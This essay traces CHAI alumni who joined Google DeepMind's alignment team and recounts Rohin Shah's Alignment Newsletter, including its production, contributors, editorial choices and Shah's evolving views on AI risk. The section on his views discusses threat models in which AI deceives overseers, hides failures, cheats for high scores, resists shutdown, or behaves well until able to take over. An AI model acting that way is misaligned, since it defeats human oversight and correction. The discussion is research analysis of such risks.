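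Dennis moved from theoretical computer science to CHAI, where he worked on unsupervised environment design. This method automatically generates varied and difficult environments for training an agent, so that it handles unfamiliar ones better. CHAI lists his current employer as Google DeepMind but doesn't name his team. The method is relevant to safety, but it is also a general way to train more capable agents, so his move is not good evidence that DeepMind recruited him for alignment research.

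### Internships as a route

Lindner did a short internship at CHAI under Shah while he was a master's student at ETH Zurich. By the time their paper on Deep RLSP came out in 2021, Shah had already moved to DeepMind. Lindner stayed at ETH for his doctorate, where Andreas Krause and Katja Hofmann supervised his dissertation on reinforcement learning from human feedback. He then joined Google DeepMind, several years after his internship. Shah leads the main alignment group there.

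There is no public evidence about how Lindner got the job, or whether his earlier internship with Shah played a part. By then he had a doctorate in a subject the team had worked on since 2017, which would have made him a strong candidate anyway. On his website, Lindner still lists learning from human feedback as his first interest, but he now also includes supervising very capable systems, testing for dangerous abilities, and monitoring. Of the three former interns whose CHAI profiles name Shah as a mentor, Lindner is the only one known to have followed him to DeepMind.

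Jenner interned at CHAI while he was a master's student in Amsterdam, working on how to interpret learned reward functions. He returned to CHAI as a doctoral student before going to DeepMind. Turner interned at CHAI during his doctorate at Oregon State University. To stop an agent from causing unwanted side effects, he proposed that it should complete its task without much changing its ability to do other things. Krakovna and her DeepMind colleagues were working on the same problem using relative reachability. Turner returned to CHAI as a research fellow in 2022 and then joined DeepMind, but he got most of his research training at Oregon State.

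Some people went from DeepMind to Berkeley. Nanda graduated in mathematics from Cambridge in 2020 and then spent about a year moving between alignment groups. He worked with Jonathan Uesato at DeepMind on learning from unreliable labels, then with the doctoral student Daniel Filan at CHAI on interpretability. He later returned to DeepMind and, according to Shah and Farquhar, leads its interpretability team. This is the same field as his CHAI project, although an internship of a few months can explain only a little of his career. Shreyas Kapur, a current doctoral student at CHAI, spent a summer at DeepMind as an undergraduate.

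Beth Barnes was in CHAI's first group of interns in 2017, when she implemented algorithms for inferring rewards and proved some of their properties. She also worked as a research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist. CHAI gives a date for the internship but not for the DeepMind job, so it isn't clear which came first. She went on to OpenAI and by July 2025 was at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do.

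CHAI names about 60 former interns, of whom at least five (Jenner, Lindner, Nanda, Rahtz and Turner) later worked at DeepMind. The number could be higher, because most of the profiles still describe people as they were during the internship. Even so, five is a small share, and other employers also hired former interns. Joe Benton, for instance, interned at CHAI before a doctorate at Oxford and was at Anthropic by July 2025.

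DeepMind's researchers now train far more people themselves. In early 2025 Shah reported that around ten members of the team had supervised about 50 outside researchers over the previous year, nearly as many people as CHAI lists as former interns in total. The work produced about 25 papers. Much of this supervision happens through programmes such as MATS, and Farquhar and Shah see it partly as an investment in the field. Some of those they advised now work at Google DeepMind, but many are at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

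### Recruits from other universities

Sebastian Farquhar, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, has co-written the team's public accounts of its work since 2024. Like Dragan, he has kept ties to a university. He holds a research fellowship in Yarin Gal's machine-learning group at Oxford, according to MATS's *Sebastian Farquhar*.

People from the Australian National University (ANU) went to both DeepMind and CHAI. Leike had been Hutter's student there, and Tom Everitt, another of Hutter's collaborators, also went to DeepMind. In 2016 Everitt and Hutter worked with Filan and Mayank Daswani on whether an advanced AI would rewrite its own goals to make them easier to achieve. They concluded that it will leave its goals unchanged only if it foresees the effects of changing them and judges those effects by its current goals. Filan then did a doctorate at CHAI under Russell. Sam Toyer,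 another of Russell's doctoral students, had been an undergraduate at ANU. Any way of thinking about idealised agents that CHAI and DeepMind researchers share may come partly from ANU.

Lindner and Rahtz both took degrees at ETH Zurich, so each could equally well appear in a history of Swiss influence on DeepMind. That is a reason to be careful about crediting CHAI for everyone who passed through it.

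A university background isn't essential. Shah wrote in his recruiting post that applicants can become research scientists without a doctorate if they can show comparable skill, and at least one recruit had worked in industry for more than ten years. By 2025 the team was offering most of its jobs in San Francisco, Mountain View or London, so a Berkeley graduate could join without leaving the Bay Area.

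### Where CHAI's alumni went

The alumni section of CHAI's staff page lists 22 people. Fifteen were doctoral students, and the rest were postdocs, fellows, engineers, an undergraduate and a member of staff.

| Present position, according to CHAI | All 22 alumni | The 15 who came as doctoral students |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 |
| Professorship | 5 | 3 |
| AI-safety nonprofit | 5 | 5 |
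| Other | 7 | 3 |

The three alumni at Google DeepMind are Shah, Dennis and Turner. DeepMind is narrowly the largest single employer on the list, but universities and safety nonprofits have each taken more of the alumni. Alumni founded several of those nonprofits themselves. Adam Gleave founded FAR.AI, with Emmons among his co-founders, and Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. The "other" row includes people at Meta, the self-driving-car company Cruise and a part of Google outside DeepMind.

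The people most closely identified with the assistance game mostly became professors, with Dragan as the main exception. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of the original paper on the game and of "The Off-Switch Game", went to MIT. Jaime Fernández Fisac, who helped solve a version in which the human deliberately teaches and the robot expects to be taught, went to Princeton.

The list is incomplete because CHAI puts some of its former students under other headings. It lists Emmons as an affiliate, still employed by Google DeepMind, and Jenner as a current graduate student. Adding both would bring the DeepMind total to five of 24 people, or four of 17 doctoral students. Dragan is listed with the faculty, and interns have their own section. The page is also unevenly updated, since it includes a student who started in autumn 2025 but still lists Barnes at OpenAI. The counts therefore give a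 rough idea of where people went after CHAI, but they are not a reliable guide to where people are today.

### How much of the growth came from Berkeley

In August 2024, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan reported that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024. When a reader asked how large the team was, one of them replied that any number between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on who was counted, and that the growth rates were based on one arbitrary way of counting.

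At these two rates, the team grew by a factor of about 1.9 (1.39 × 1.37) in some 20 months. A team of 30 in August 2024 would have had about 16 members at the start of 2023, and a team of 50 about 26. The net gain was therefore between 14 and 24 people.

Shah joined before this 20-month period and Jenner after it. Rahtz probably joined before it too, since his CHAI profile uses DeepMind's name from before the April 2023 merger. That leaves Dennis, Dragan, Emmons, Lindner, Nanda and Turner. If all six joined the team during the period, people with some connection to CHAI would account for a quarter to two-fifths of its net growth.

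This is a generous upper limit. Dennis may never have belonged to the team, Dragan ran the larger organisation around it, and Emmons was probably still mentoring at CHAI in the summer of 2024. Net growth also excludes replacements for people who left, so the share of all new hires would be lower. Of the six, only Dennis and Emmons had been Berkeley doctoral students. Most of the people who roughly doubled the team came from elsewhere.

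### Departures

Emmons is the only Berkeley recruit who has clearly left DeepMind. Foresight Institute's earlier biography, *Scott Emmons*, lists him as a research scientist at Google DeepMind, but by December 2025 MATS described him as independent. If he arrived after the summer of 2024, he stayed for less than a year and a half.

Others who left had no apparent connection with CHAI. Geoffrey Irving, who led Scalable Alignment in 2022, was at the UK's AI Security Institute by July 2025. Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai, neither of whom appears on CHAI's staff page, resigned over safety in September 2026. Engels, who had belonged to the AGI safety team, warned that AI could cause "immense harm" within five years, the Hindustan Times reported in *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’*. Chughtai was concerned that AI was advancing faster than alignment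 research, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*.

These departures are too few to show whether Berkeley people stay longer than others. Without Emmons, and with no evidence that Dennis joined the team, Shah and Jenner are the only former Berkeley doctoral students now known to work on it.

### Leaders more than numbers

Those two and a handful of former interns and fellows are a small part of a group that had at least 30 members in 2024, but Shah heads the group, Dragan directs the organisation around it and Nanda runs interpretability. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, part of an outside survey of the field, lists six people for the company's safety work: Shah, Dragan, Turner, Nanda, Jenner and Jonah Brown-Cohen. All but Brown-Cohen appear on CHAI's staff page. The list, labelled only "some names", probably favours people who were already well known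 among alignment researchers, so it is a reasonable measure of prominence but a bad sample of the staff.

Shah doesn't usually assign projects. Team members pick their own, as long as they can find enough collaborators and convince him that the project could plausibly reduce risk. Frontier Safety is a partial exception, with more direct assignment. In 2025, Shah guessed that his views determined about half of the team's priorities, through his formal authority, his arguments and other people's deference to him, though he called this "a completely made up number". Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours has introduced him as one of the more influential people to come out of the field of AGI safety.

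Shah's influence differs from CHAI's, however. By his own account he had given up the central assumption of his thesis before he left Berkeley, and he had been at DeepMind for about four years when he made that estimate. In the same post he wrote that he had once thought the team should work on whatever seemed most important, but now preferred projects that Google could eventually put into practice, or that needed the computing power and confidential knowledge of a large AI company. A university centre has neither, so this part of his outlook must come more from DeepMind than from Berkeley.

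Hiring gives the leaders another way to shape the team. Farquhar and Shah ask applicants for a short note on why they want to join, which a staff member reads. Those who pass a screening interview face about four more. The team looks for people who believe that AGI may come soon and could threaten humanity's existence. Farquhar and Shah also describe how their approach differs from Anthropic's and OpenAI's, including a preference for producing evidence over advocacy. They say they do this mainly to attract candidates who like their approach. Researchers from Oxford or Zurich who are hired this way are likely to agree with Shah on much before they start, even if they have never worked with anyone from CHAI.

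## How each issue of the newsletter was made

Shah wrote most of the Alignment Newsletter himself, so researchers who had never met him could learn how he thought by reading it. Nearly everything known about how he made it comes from his own accounts, the fullest of which is *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019).

### From a seminar to a public launch

At a CHAI seminar, someone suggested that members take turns searching for new papers and emailing the links to the others. Shah already did this for himself every week, so he offered to do it for the whole group. In TalkRL's *DeepMind Research Scientist Dr. Rohin Shah on Value Alignment*, an interview recorded in March 2022, he recalled that his first emails were only lists of links. After a couple of weeks he added a sentence on what each paper was about and who might want to read it. Later he wrote summaries long enough that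 most colleagues could skip the paper, and they urged him to make the emails public. In his 2019 account, however, he planned short summaries from the beginning.

Shah sent the newsletter only to people at CHAI for a little under two months. He thought people had limited patience for new projects, and would be less willing to try the next one if the newsletter started badly and fizzled out. By the fourth internal issue he had more links than he could summarise, so he began sending some without summaries. He also sorted the items into more categories. Before launching, he privately committed to at least six months of issues, as long as other people found them valuable.

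The first public issue went out on 9 April 2018 to only Shah and a test recipient. In 2022, he estimated that the format took another 10 to 15 issues to settle.

### Finding the papers

Shah found material through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a website for sorting through papers on the preprint server arXiv. In one issue from April 2018, three items on AI policy had no summary, only a note referring readers to *Import AI*, a general AI newsletter.

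Two of these sources got worse within a year. Twitter showed him more and more attention-grabbing or controversial posts unrelated to research, although he tried not to click on them. Arxiv Sanity had been his main source of academic work, but by April 2019 it was "basically not working any more", and he didn't know why. He asked readers for suggestions and said that if the trouble continued, he might summarise academic papers that interested him whether or not they were recent.

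While he struggled to find new academic papers, blog posts were arriving faster than he could summarise them. The Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion closely tied to LessWrong, had opened during the newsletter's first year and added a great deal that he wanted to cover.

### The database and the script

Each item went into the database, a spreadsheet that also held a few papers not in the newsletter. Shah had built it before the launch to replace a Google Doc of his own reading. He told readers to think of him as someone who maintained a giant spreadsheet of alignment papers and incidentally sent out a weekly list of changes to it.

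Someone reviewing the literature on a topic could therefore go to its category and use the summaries from old issues to decide what to read in full. Someone who came across an interesting paper could search for its title and see what Shah had thought of it. Shah used the database a couple of times a week, often to remind himself of his own opinion, though he admitted that it was easier for him to search than for anyone else. In issue #162, in 2021, he told readers about another way to search it, an app by Ozzie Gooen called AI Safety Papers, which Shah believed contained every item up to a certain date, with the summaries.

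For each paper he covered fully, Shah wrote a summary and usually an opinion, and assigned the paper a category such as interpretability or AI governance. He also put a few items at the top of the issue as highlights because he thought other researchers should know about them.

A script he had written then turned the new entries into an email. It stopped with an error if, for example, an entry had an opinion but no summary, or listed a summariser it didn't recognise. It could also produce two editions from the same entries, one for the public and one for CHAI that kept his harsher criticisms.

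Shah chose a spreadsheet and his own code over specialised newsletter software so that he could change the system easily. When a second writer joined, Shah added a "Summarizer" column and changed a few lines of code. Later he created a tag that automatically linked to an earlier entry. He had been copying those links by hand and was a little embarrassed that he hadn't thought of automating this sooner.

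Once the summaries were ready, someone still had to assemble the issue by hand, send it to proofreaders, correct the typos and update the database. This took about half an hour per issue, according to *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter* (Shah, 2019). Shah also posted the issues on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Twitter. In 2019 he complained that the newsletter was "a giant wall of text" and asked for a volunteer to improve it, as long as the result took him no more than about half an hour a week. The newsletter got a new design in March 2020.

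### Advertisements and explanations

By 2021 Shah distinguished two kinds of summary. An advertisement gives the problem and the results, with little about how the authors got them, to help readers decide whether to read the paper. An explanation also sets out the main ideas behind the results, with examples and definitions of jargon, so that readers can learn those ideas without reading the paper.

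Issue #173, whose text accompanies the recording in Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, has a good example of each. The item on Charlie Rogers-Smith's guide to pursuing a career in technical alignment is an advertisement, because it repeats none of the guide's advice. Shah strongly recommended the guide to anyone considering such a career and said it was much more detailed than his own list of frequently asked questions, which he used to recommend.

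In one summary, Shah explained a paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind on how developers with a fixed amount of computing power should divide it between making a language model larger and training it on more text. He gave the main result first. DeepMind's model Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) as the company's earlier model Gopher, but was trained on four times as much text. Training took the same amount of computing power for both, and Chinchilla did better on a wide variety of measures. Shah then told readers they could skip to his opinion, and worked through the derivation for those who kept reading.

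Let C be the computing power available, N the best number of parameters and D the best amount of text. The paper assumes that N and D both grow as powers of C, where k₁ and k₂ are constants:

N = k₁Cᵃ and D = k₂Cᵇ

The computing power needed for training is proportional to N × D, so a + b must equal 1. To estimate a, the DeepMind researchers trained models of several sizes at one value of C. They fitted a parabola to the models' errors, and its lowest point gave the best size for that value of C. Repeating this for other values of C showed how quickly the best size grows. This method gave a = 0.49, and two others gave 0.5 and 0.46.

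Shah rounded a and b to 0.5. With ten times the computing power, a developer should then use about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text, since 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2. An earlier paper had estimated a = 0.74 and b = 0.26, which would mean 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much text.

In his opinion, people who predict when advanced AI will arrive by extrapolating from recent progress should expect it sooner, because the result meant that developers could now get better models from the same computing power. The effect was less clear for forecasts based on "biological anchors", which estimate how much computation advanced AI will need by comparing it with biological systems such as the human brain. Training a model of any given size now seemed to take more computing power than was assumed in those forecasts, which could make their predicted dates later.

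The summary contains one slip, calling existing models "overtrained" when Hoffmann and colleagues had found that they were trained on too little text for their size. The rest of the summary makes the correct meaning clear.

Over the years Shah wrote fewer advertisements for papers and more explanations of them. His summaries grew longer, and he covered fewer items per issue. He gave some subjects a whole issue, including assistance games and the biological-anchors forecast. An advertisement sends readers to the paper, where they can judge it for themselves, but many readers of an explanation will know the paper only through Shah's account.

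### The cost in hours

Shah spent about 15 hours on each issue. He estimated that the 52 issues he had sent by the newsletter's first anniversary took 700 to 800 hours in total.

He would have done some of this reading anyway. At first he wanted to read and summarise many papers for his own benefit, so the newsletter added only four or five hours to his week. By April 2019 he was less keen to read so widely, and the newsletter added eight to ten hours. He estimated the extra time over the whole year at 300 to 400 hours, about as much as two of his research projects had taken together, including writing the papers and giving talks. One of those projects was on inferring preferences from the state of the world.

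### Contributors

Richard Ngo volunteered in September 2018 and summarised work on a range of topics. Dan Hendrycks joined soon afterwards and concentrated on robustness, meaning how well models perform on unfamiliar inputs or inputs designed to fool them, and on how models handle uncertainty. Together they spent two to five hours on each issue. Shah still spent about as much time as before, because the summaries were becoming more detailed.

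In April 2019 Shah considered paying more people to write summaries but preferred to cover a smaller share of the literature. Four months later he changed his mind. He had a backlog of more than 100 articles, partly because more work was coming out and partly because he was spending less time on the newsletter. He also thought his firmer opinions had made him worse at seeing other people's posts from their point of view, and he hoped more writers would bring a wider range of views.

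He asked for contributors who were likely to write at least 20 summaries, four of them in the first month. Experts in a topic he seldom covered, such as formal verification, could instead commit to summarising the relevant papers for six months. Applicants had to submit a sample summary and opinion, which he expected to take one to four hours. He said he might be able to pay contributors but had not yet thought much about it.

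CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) announced the results that September. The newsletter had eight active summarisers, everyone who helped could choose to be paid, and Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher. Shah recruited six people through the call, so the eight were probably those six plus Ngo and Hendrycks.

The new writers got the newsletter back to a weekly schedule and reduced Shah's workload, and they were easier to train than he had expected. But by April 2021, more than half of his nine contributors had stopped writing summaries, and the others wrote only occasionally. He said that most of the new recruits had written a fair number of good summaries before they stopped, but he didn't give their individual reasons. He chose not to recruit regularly to replace them, because he was covering fewer papers and the newsletter had become more a record of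 his own views. The newsletter ended up smaller, as he had preferred in 2019, but without the wider range of opinion he had hoped extra writers would bring.

Arndt, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, still helped with publishing in 2021. Sawyer Bernath of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university researchers, also helped. Issues from Shah's time at DeepMind carried a note that the views were his own. The newsletter was therefore never a DeepMind publication, even when an issue, such as #173, was mainly about DeepMind's research.

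### Mandarin and audio versions

Volunteers translated and recorded the newsletter. Xiaohu Zhu had begun translating it into Mandarin by April 2019, and Shah copied the translations to the newsletter's main page, hoping that more AI researchers in China would read them. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, recorded issues as a podcast, reading the summaries and opinions as written. The recording of #173 lasts 17 minutes.

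### Gaps and the last issue

When the newsletter reached its third anniversary in April 2021, Shah was surprised that it was only at issue #145, since a weekly newsletter would have reached #157. He remembered skipping a couple of weeks, but had forgotten that it came out only every two weeks in the summer of 2019 until he found a mention of this in his old call for contributors.

The issue numbers and dates show how the pace changed:

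| Period | Issues | Approximate weeks |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 to April 2019 | 52 | 52 |
| April 2019 to April 2021 | 93 | 104 |
| April 2021 to 23 January 2022 | 26 | 41 |
| 23 January to 21 July 2022 | 2 | 26 |

The newsletter slowed to about two issues every three weeks in the year after Shah joined DeepMind, then stopped for more than five months. During that break, he told TalkRL that he had been busy but intended to make it weekly again. He also said he would probably start hiring for his own team at DeepMind within a month.

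Issue #172 of the Alignment Newsletter appeared in early July 2022. It contained only job advertisements, prizes and other announcements whose deadlines had not yet passed, with no research summaries. Shah apologised for the gap, saying he had been very busy and was also "a bit tired of writing it". He planned to start again but would not promise an issue every week.

He published only one more issue, #173. It went up on LessWrong on 20 July 2022, according to New Savanna's *Effects of scaling model parameters, but not number of tokens* (2022), a blog post that reproduced part of it. The podcast version followed a day later and is the last episode listed. Shah's index of issues on LessWrong, *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), also ends at #173, with no farewell post.

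Shah appears never to have announced that the newsletter was over or explained why he stopped. He came closest in July 2022, when he explained a break that he thought had ended. His growing responsibilities at DeepMind are a likely cause, since he was leading the Alignment team by then. They can't be the whole explanation, because he had found reading papers less useful since 2019, when he was still a student.

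In 2019 he had also said that if he ever decided to stop, he would keep writing for three more months, for stability, while he worked out what should happen to the newsletter. Nothing suggests that he made such a decision in 2022. EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter*, a reference page on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, still says that he "continues to run it", but its latest figures date from May 2022.

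## What the newsletter included, left out and argued

Shah's first aim was to tell technical researchers what to read, especially outside their own specialities. He still put this first a year later, in the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*. This aim required broad coverage, and he thought it would be nice for the database to become a fairly complete record of AI safety research. He admitted that it lacked work from before 2018 and that he often left out good papers on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents, because he found them hard to understand.

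MIRI, one of the field's oldest groups, specialised in agent foundations. Shah, then a student, had limited expertise in that area, so his newsletter covered less of MIRI's work. He was open about this, and when a reader asked for a digest of each year's most important papers, he suggested starting from someone else's annual review, which might include agent foundations papers he hadn't summarised.

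He later gave two whole issues to theories by MIRI's Scott Garrabrant, #127 in December 2020 and #163 in September 2021. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Alignment Newsletter Podcast* reproduces the opening of #163, where Shah warned that he had taken more liberties than usual and that Garrabrant might not agree with his interpretation. Shah introduced the theory through his own comparison with deep learning, a convenient starting point for machine-learning researchers. A neural network learns which features of its data matter, whereas existing theories of cause and effect start from features that someone has already listed. Garrabrant's theory does not require such a list.

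By April 2021 he had firmer opinions about what researchers needed to know, and he now chose articles partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding of alignment. He said other researchers would probably pick quite a different set, especially of academic papers. He told readers that the newsletter had become a worse overview of the field, though he still thought it was a pretty good one.

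Shah started the newsletter when he was new to the subject and his views seemed to change wildly every couple of months. They settled soon after the first anniversary. In May 2021, after readers asked about his editorial policy, he wrote in issue #149 that he generally summarised only articles with something conceptually new in them. This policy excludes most replications and small improvements. He had already warned readers not to treat his choices as a judgment of anyone's work. Steady progress on learning from human feedback, for example, might be very important to the world and still not be worth other researchers' time to read about.

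Shah could easily point out gaps in his knowledge, but readers had more trouble spotting gaps that came from his opinions. When a paper was missing, they couldn't tell whether he had rejected it or never seen it.

### Shah's view of AI risk

In 2019 Shah said he was generally opposed to "the Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm" of AI safety. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute. In the classic argument, as Shah described it, an AI system is a powerful general intelligence with a goal plugged into it. If the goal is wrong, the system pursues it anyway and causes a catastrophe. The system would also resist being switched off, like Russell's coffee-fetching robot.

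On 6 August 2019, while still a student at CHAI, he explained his doubts to AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI might develop (*Conversation with Rohin Shah*). Shah estimated a chance of about 90% that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those then concerned about the long-term future did nothing more. The estimate was extremely rough, and he hadn't adjusted it for other researchers' opinions. It also left out other dangers, such as people gradually handing the economy to AI systems until they had little say in it.

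His main reason was that AI would improve gradually. He expected systems to fail in minor ways before they could fail catastrophically, and developers to correct the underlying faults instead of patching the symptoms. He pointed to the large amount of research on fairness that followed the discovery of biased systems. When the interviewers asked about an AI that hid its failures, Shah agreed that extinction would almost certainly involve deception, but said he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an AI deceiving people earlier, in a less harmful case. He conceded that he had no particular argument against the possibility that developers would mistake deliberate concealment for an ordinary error. If they did, gradual progress would protect them much less.

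Shah called his next reason "a lot sketchier". Image classifiers often rely on odd features, and he joked about one with a detector for "lemon tennis balls". But he expected more capable systems to use concepts closer to people's own, such as objects, causes and deception, because those are useful for understanding the world. Researchers might then find the part of a network that recognises when one person is deceiving another.

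Shah also doubted that future AI would divide neatly into a goal and an intelligence. Training gives a network many rules of thumb that have tended to earn reward, much as evolution gave people appetites rather than a wish to have as many descendants as possible. This made him less confident in the classic argument, though he wasn't sure it made AI safer.

AI Impacts recorded that he was less confident than MIRI that anyone could prove AI systems safe. This was an awkward view for a student at a centre that aimed at "provably beneficial" AI, and it fits his later account of having moved away from his thesis's premise by mid-2019.

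These opinions soon reached subscribers in issue #80. Its title, "Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists", closely follows the wording of Shah's 90% estimate. The issue drew 95 comments on LessWrong, by far the most of any in his index. In 2021 he said he still felt pretty good about what he had said in August 2019.

Issue #166, in October 2021, led with a series by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who argued that this could be the most important century in history because AI might bring explosive growth or extinction. Shah had been uneasy about how grand such claims sound, but an argument about ordinary growth reassured him. At 2% a year, an economy becomes about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times larger in 8,200 years (1.02⁸²⁰⁰). That is physically implausible, so growth at this rate can last for fewer than 82 centuries. Claiming that ours is the most important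 of 82 centuries is much less extraordinary than claiming that it is the most important of all the centuries there will ever be. Shah wrote in his summary that the result would be several of today's economies for every atom in the universe. That is correct for our galaxy, which has roughly 10⁷⁰ atoms, but not for the observable universe, which has about 10⁸⁰.

Shah gave his most direct answer to Yudkowsky in issue #171, in January 2022. Its first highlight was a dialogue between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, a former contributor to the newsletter. Yudkowsky argued that developers will keep improving AI until it can make plans that change the world, which requires forecasting consequences and looking for ways around obstacles. He argued that developers select systems for impressive results, which does nothing to ensure that the plans have good aims. Most aims are easier to achieve with more power,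 so he expects extinction by default.

Ngo suggested using less dangerous systems, such as AI that helps with alignment research or that describes plans without carrying them out. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to make a real difference to alignment research would already be dangerous, and that a plan can kill the people who follow it if they don't understand it.

Shah agreed that this kind of planning is a major danger and that developers will eventually build systems capable of it, but he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He thought partial safeguards like Ngo's would raise the level of intelligence at which AI becomes deadly, perhaps by enough for people to use AI to end the danger before reaching that level. He also thought an AI's goals might turn out good enough without much effort, and he expected some coordination to avoid the riskiest projects. He called the first two possibilities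 only "non-trivially probable". That is enough to reject near-certain doom, but nowhere near enough for 90% safety without his further belief that progress will be gradual.

By 2023 Shah was also concerned with how companies work. 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* reports his view that knowing how to align AI isn't enough, because managers must choose the right methods and their staff must know how to apply them. He had become slightly more optimistic, partly because people are muddle-headed and not very goal-directed, which recalls his 2019 doubts about separating intelligence from goals.

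In the December 2025 interview with Wiblin, Shah considered catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely. He thought the arguments justified a lot of work on prevention, but none led him to expect disaster by default. Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith have argued that mistaken human feedback could teach AI systems to deceive. Shah told 80,000 Hours that this could happen quite easily. But he expected companies to train AI on tasks lasting a week or a month at most, which would naturally produce a system that cheats to get a high score within that time. A system that sets out to take over the world would need much longer-term goals. He accepted that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones and knew of no argument that ruled this out. Much of his disagreement with Cotra and Carlsmith is about how likely deception is to carry over in this way.

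He still expected to see many problems in advance, but he was more explicit than in 2019 about how that could fail. Safety methods have to keep working after AI becomes powerful enough to take over, and an AI that knew when this point would come might behave well until then. He also said today's well-behaved models hadn't reassured him much, because his original worries were about superhuman systems whose arguments people can't follow and whose reasoning may be alien to them. This is compatible with his position in 2019, when he expected AI to become easier to understand as it improved but eventually to go beyond human concepts.

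Wiblin introduced Shah as disagreeing with most people who work on AI safety. The person who reposted the interview on LessWrong as *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety* also disagreed with him, especially about how difficult alignment will be. So when Shah began choosing articles by how well they fitted his own view, he was applying a disputed position rather than a neutral summary of what the field believed.

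### Three late issues

Issues #169, #171 and #173 appeared between November 2021 and July 2022, when Shah was already at DeepMind and had settled on this way of choosing what to include.

In the highlight of #169, DJ Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind trained an AI, without any recordings of human players, to work with people in *Overcooked*, a video game in which players cook together. They trained several agents to play with copies of themselves and saved versions of each at different stages. The final agent then practised with all the saved versions, including the early, clumsy ones. It became flexible enough to play well with humans, and it scored significantly higher than an agent trained with a model of human play. Shah saw this as one of two general ways to build AI, in which developers train a system broadly and only later apply it to a particular task. He thought it was still unclear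 which way is better, because a broadly trained agent won't learn the quirks of human players that a more specialised one could exploit.

The next two items were about inferring people's goals from their imperfect behaviour. Daniel Jarrett, Alihan Hüyük and colleagues at Cambridge offered a general framework and applied it to a medical dataset. They concluded that doctors appeared less optimistic when diagnosing dementia in women and elderly patients. Shah called the paper "an incredible work of scholarship" and recommended it as a starting point for literature reviews.

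Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Berkeley found that a person's mistakes can reveal more about their preferences than perfect behaviour. Someone who always chooses the best option shows nothing about how they rank the others. But a machine with the wrong model of those mistakes can infer the wrong reward. Shah was surprised that one common model of human choice performed so badly, because his earlier paper had found it much less harmful. He suggested that the results differed because the new study measured the accuracy of the inferred reward, while his measured how well a machine performed when it acted on that reward. Chan agreed that this was at least part of the explanation.

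Issue #169 also covered a forecast by Matthew Barnett, who extrapolated recent trends and concluded that language models would probably match human writing within a decade or two if the trends held. Shah broadly adopted the forecast, lengthened it a little, and added that AI able to transform society would come significantly later. The issue also included a podcast interview with Shah, a study of recommendation systems that learn to polarise their users, and job advertisements from OpenAI and others.

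Issue #171 followed the Ngo dialogue with one between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, on whether AI progress will come in sudden jumps. Shah thought they were mostly talking past each other, so he summarised their positions separately. One argument for jumps was that a machine with 19 of its 20 parts may do nothing useful until someone adds the last. An argument against them was that metrics many people are working hard to improve tend to rise smoothly, because no single new idea adds much.

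In #173, five of the six research and career items were from DeepMind. Besides the Chinchilla paper, they covered the following work:

- *Gopher*. This language model has 280 billion parameters and beat the previous best results on 100 of 124 tests. Increasing the model's size helped most in subjects such as medicine and science, and had little or even a negative effect on mathematics, logic and common sense. Shah gave no separate opinion.
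- *Harms from language models*. Laura Weidinger and colleagues listed six kinds, from discrimination to environmental damage. Shah gave no opinion, but he noted that they didn't cover alignment and referred readers to another paper by some of the same people.
- *Learning by watching*. An agent learned to follow an expert through an unfamiliar landscape and remember the route after the expert had gone. It could also learn from a human player, although it had trained only with bots. Shah liked the way the researchers had identified what made this possible.
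- *Looking up text*. A model with 7 billion parameters that could search a huge collection of documents often matched or beat Gopher. Shah gave no opinion, but he pointed out that the tests were of a kind where searching was especially likely to help.

The sixth item was Charlie Rogers-Smith's career guide.

### Common headings for separate groups

The newsletter sorted articles by subject, under headings such as "Learning human intent", "Robustness" and "Forecasting". Entries listed the authors and who wrote the summary, but seldom where the authors worked. In #169, the Cambridge framework and the Berkeley study of human mistakes appeared together under "Learning human intent", with nothing to show that they came from different research communities.

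Links between entries reinforced the impression that research groups were working on common problems and building on each other's results. The summary of Gopher, for example, linked to earlier entries on OpenAI's GPT models and on a test of truthfulness.

Every group's work also headlined an issue. Between #69 and #89, the titles in Shah's index included ones on Russell's new book, a DeepMind program that mastered Atari games and Go, the thoughts of a MIRI employee, and the training of OpenAI's game-playing system. The title of #89 referred to a "unifying formalism" for learning preferences, the Berkeley theory of reward-rational choice.

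The picture of a single field was partly accurate, since CHAI and DeepMind had both worked on reward learning for years. It was less accurate for MIRI, which disagreed with many other researchers about what makes AI dangerous. Subject headings don't show such disagreements, because two papers can both study human preferences but assume very different reasons why AI might ignore them. Shah sometimes covered the disagreement directly. Issue #171 contrasted alignment "optimists" with "pessimists", and #96 was about a debate between him and another researcher, Buck Shlegeris.

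### The rule against strong criticism

From the beginning, Shah avoided strong criticism of particular pieces of research in the public newsletter. His main reason was that such criticism was often too harsh or rested on a misunderstanding. He estimated that when he had a bad impression of a paper, there was about a 90% chance that he would think better of it after talking to its authors. He also worried that the newsletter influenced many people in the field, so he wanted to give space to views he disagreed with and not attack a weak version of them. He didn't want to alienate people, either.

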